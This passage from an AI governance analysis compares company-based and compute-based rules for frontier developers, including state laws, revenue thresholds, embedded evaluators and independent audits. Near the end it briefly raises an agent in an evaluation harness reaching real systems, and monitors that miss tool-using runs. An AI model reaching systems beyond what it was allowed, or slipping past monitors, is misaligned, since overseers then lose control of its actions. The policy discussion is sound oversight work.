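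Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI with banking and medicine. US law regulates drugs one at a time, because what a maker does after a drug leaves the factory rarely makes that drug more dangerous. A failure in a bank's processes, however, can quickly make a safe financial product risky. The banking comparison works well for a model behind an online service, where the developer can change the filters at any time, but less well for downloaded copies of M.

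### Duties that don't depend on a new model

A company-based law could require developers to report regularly on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies they had found in the models and systems they were training, storing or deploying, and on the tests they had used. Between reports, developers might also have to disclose any major decision likely to substantially increase capability or the risk of severe harm. This requirement would apply whether the developer called the result a new model, a fine-tune or a better scaffold.

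The paper leaves open how strict the duties should be. Disclosure is the lightest option. A stricter law might require a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or independent auditors for the riskiest decisions. The strictest could subject AI developers to the licences and constant inspections that apply to nuclear power plants.

Regular reports would be an improvement because companies could not avoid them by arguing that an update was minor. The duty to disclose major decisions is harder to apply because, as with OpenAI's rule on incremental updates, a company would have to predict a capability gain before measuring it. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that measuring capabilities will remain difficult, and say only that their approach avoids adding a dispute over definitions. But companies could still dispute what counts as "substantial," as they now dispute what counts as a "new model."

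### How three states combine the tests

California's SB 53, New York's amended RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 (the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*) all combine a model test with a company test. A company becomes a frontier developer by training a broadly capable model with more than 10^26 operations. It becomes a *large* frontier developer, with heavier duties, if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. The company test can therefore only narrow the set of companies that meet the model test.

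Four invented companies show how this differs from the Carnegie proposal:

| Company | Largest training run | Yearly revenue | Yearly AI research spending | State laws | $1 billion spending trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established developer | 2×10^26 | $5 billion | $3 billion | Full duties | Covered |
| Startup with one large model | 2×10^26 | $100 million | $600 million | Lighter duties | Not covered |
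| Research lab with no product | 2×10^26 | None | $2 billion | Lighter duties | Covered |
| Developer of many mid-sized models | 6×10^25 | $5 billion | $2 billion | None | Covered |

In California and Illinois, the lighter duties include reporting critical safety incidents and publishing basic facts about each new frontier model, such as its intended uses. Large developers must also publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments. The research lab avoids these additional duties because its revenue is low, but a company can train a very dangerous model without being commercially successful.

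In July 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) proposed a $100 million revenue threshold "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups", and independent audits from 2030. By September the bill's sponsors had responded to opposition by raising the threshold to $500 million and dropping the audits, according to the committee's later *SB 53* analysis.

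New York's original RAISE Act was closer to the Carnegie proposal. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says that it covered developers that spent more than $5 million on compute for one frontier model and more than $100 million in total. The amendments replaced this with the revenue test. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that New York also exempts accredited universities doing academic research.

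Illinois requires the audits that California dropped. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor can see unredacted documents, though the developer may insist that they stay on its premises. Payment can't depend on the findings, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor must assess the developer's internal controls as well as its compliance. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

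### Evaluators inside the company

The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI pledged in September 2026 would examine the company as well as its models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model isn't enough, because many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model. Someone who has only the weights can't tell whether the company monitors every internal deployment or how its staff respond to alarms. Apollo stood to gain from this argument, as OpenAI later chose it as an assessor. But the attack on Hugging Face supports the argument, because one of the models involved was a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

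Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Accenture, a consulting firm. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access by 15 October and will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and has held early talks with Hugging Face. thezvi points out that OpenAI described its November agreements with four outside assessors as fulfilling the voluntary White House Accord, which companies signed in September, but did not mention Sam Altman's stronger pledge.

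Accenture's independence is open to question. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Illinois's ban on financial interests might exclude such a partner from its audits, but the act's list of definitions doesn't include the term.

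Access alone also gives an evaluator little direction. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove specific safety claims. Developer A might claim, for example, that it monitors every run in which M has tools. An evaluator could then search A's records for a run that the monitors missed.

### Small firms, split companies and vague duties

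CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* sets out the case for keeping a compute test. Compute correlates strongly with capability among models of the same type. It is relatively easy to measure and verify, and a high threshold exempts small developers automatically.

Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), which predates the Carnegie paper, describes a compute threshold as an "initial filter". A rough measure may be good enough to select models for a closer look, since further tests can clear the harmless ones. It is less adequate when a dangerous model falls below the threshold, because nobody then runs those tests. Small reasoning models like o1-mini make such misses more likely.

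A company test can miss dangerous models too. The $1 billion trigger wouldn't cover a firm that spent $200 million a year, even if its model were as dangerous as its largest competitor's. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer if dangerous abilities spread widely. They suggest a separate set of company rules while the number of such firms is manageable, and heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure. California's legislature also found that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law, according to the copy of the enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

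*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that regulators could find the important developers because training at scale took huge amounts of scarce hardware and energy, which governments could track. If developers come to need less of both, a spending test will become less effective, as will the compute test.

Legislators could cover any company that meets either test, an option Ball and Ramakrishnan mention. This would include both the startup and the research lab from the table. The startup's burden would be heavier than under current law, unless legislators kept its duties light.

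A company might also split its spending among subsidiaries to stay below a threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to look through such arrangements, for example by using banking's tests of common control. So few companies are at the frontier that an attempt would be obvious. The state laws partly address the problem by adding up affiliates' revenue. SB 53's definitions don't do the same for compute, so two subsidiaries that each did part of a training run might argue that neither had trained a frontier model. Illinois makes that argument harder by defining a "person" to include a group acting in concert.

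Vague duties are a more serious weakness. A law that tells a company to manage its risks may let the company decide what that means. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the American advocacy group ARI, says that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate, and that each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own commitments. The first claim seems right about the three state laws. An Illinois developer could weaken its framework, publish its reasons within 30 days and still pass an audit if it followed the weaker version.

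More specific rules could come from a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body that writes and enforces rules under a government agency's supervision. An article in Lawfare says that the executive branch is considering one for AI and that the organisation's rules would bind every frontier developer. The developers might capture such a body, so the article focuses on how it would be governed and how it would relate to the supervising agency.

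### What a company test would cover around Model M

Suppose developer A spends $2 billion a year on AI research. The sample trigger would cover A, and its regular reports could include M, the internal checkpoint without refusal training, and the tests A runs with its evaluation harness. An embedded evaluator could also check which real systems an agent could reach from that harness.

The employee's script and the spreadsheet of test scores are also part of A's activities, but a company test doesn't determine how closely anyone should check them. A would still have to rank them, as banks do.

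The state laws cover much less of this. M is below their compute threshold, so if it is A's largest model, none of them applies. Even if A had also trained a larger model and met the revenue test, the safety frameworks required in California and Illinois would have to cover only its frontier models, so they could leave out M's checkpoint even though A, which stores it, would be a large frontier developer.

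The hospital supplier would almost certainly spend too little to meet the $1 billion threshold. Company B would probably fall short too, unless it had a large research programme. In New York, B's size wouldn't matter, because companies that only use, host or build on other developers' models aren't frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

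A company-based law could still require A to consider fine-tuned copies and agents before publishing M's weights, but only the supplier and B could test what they later built.
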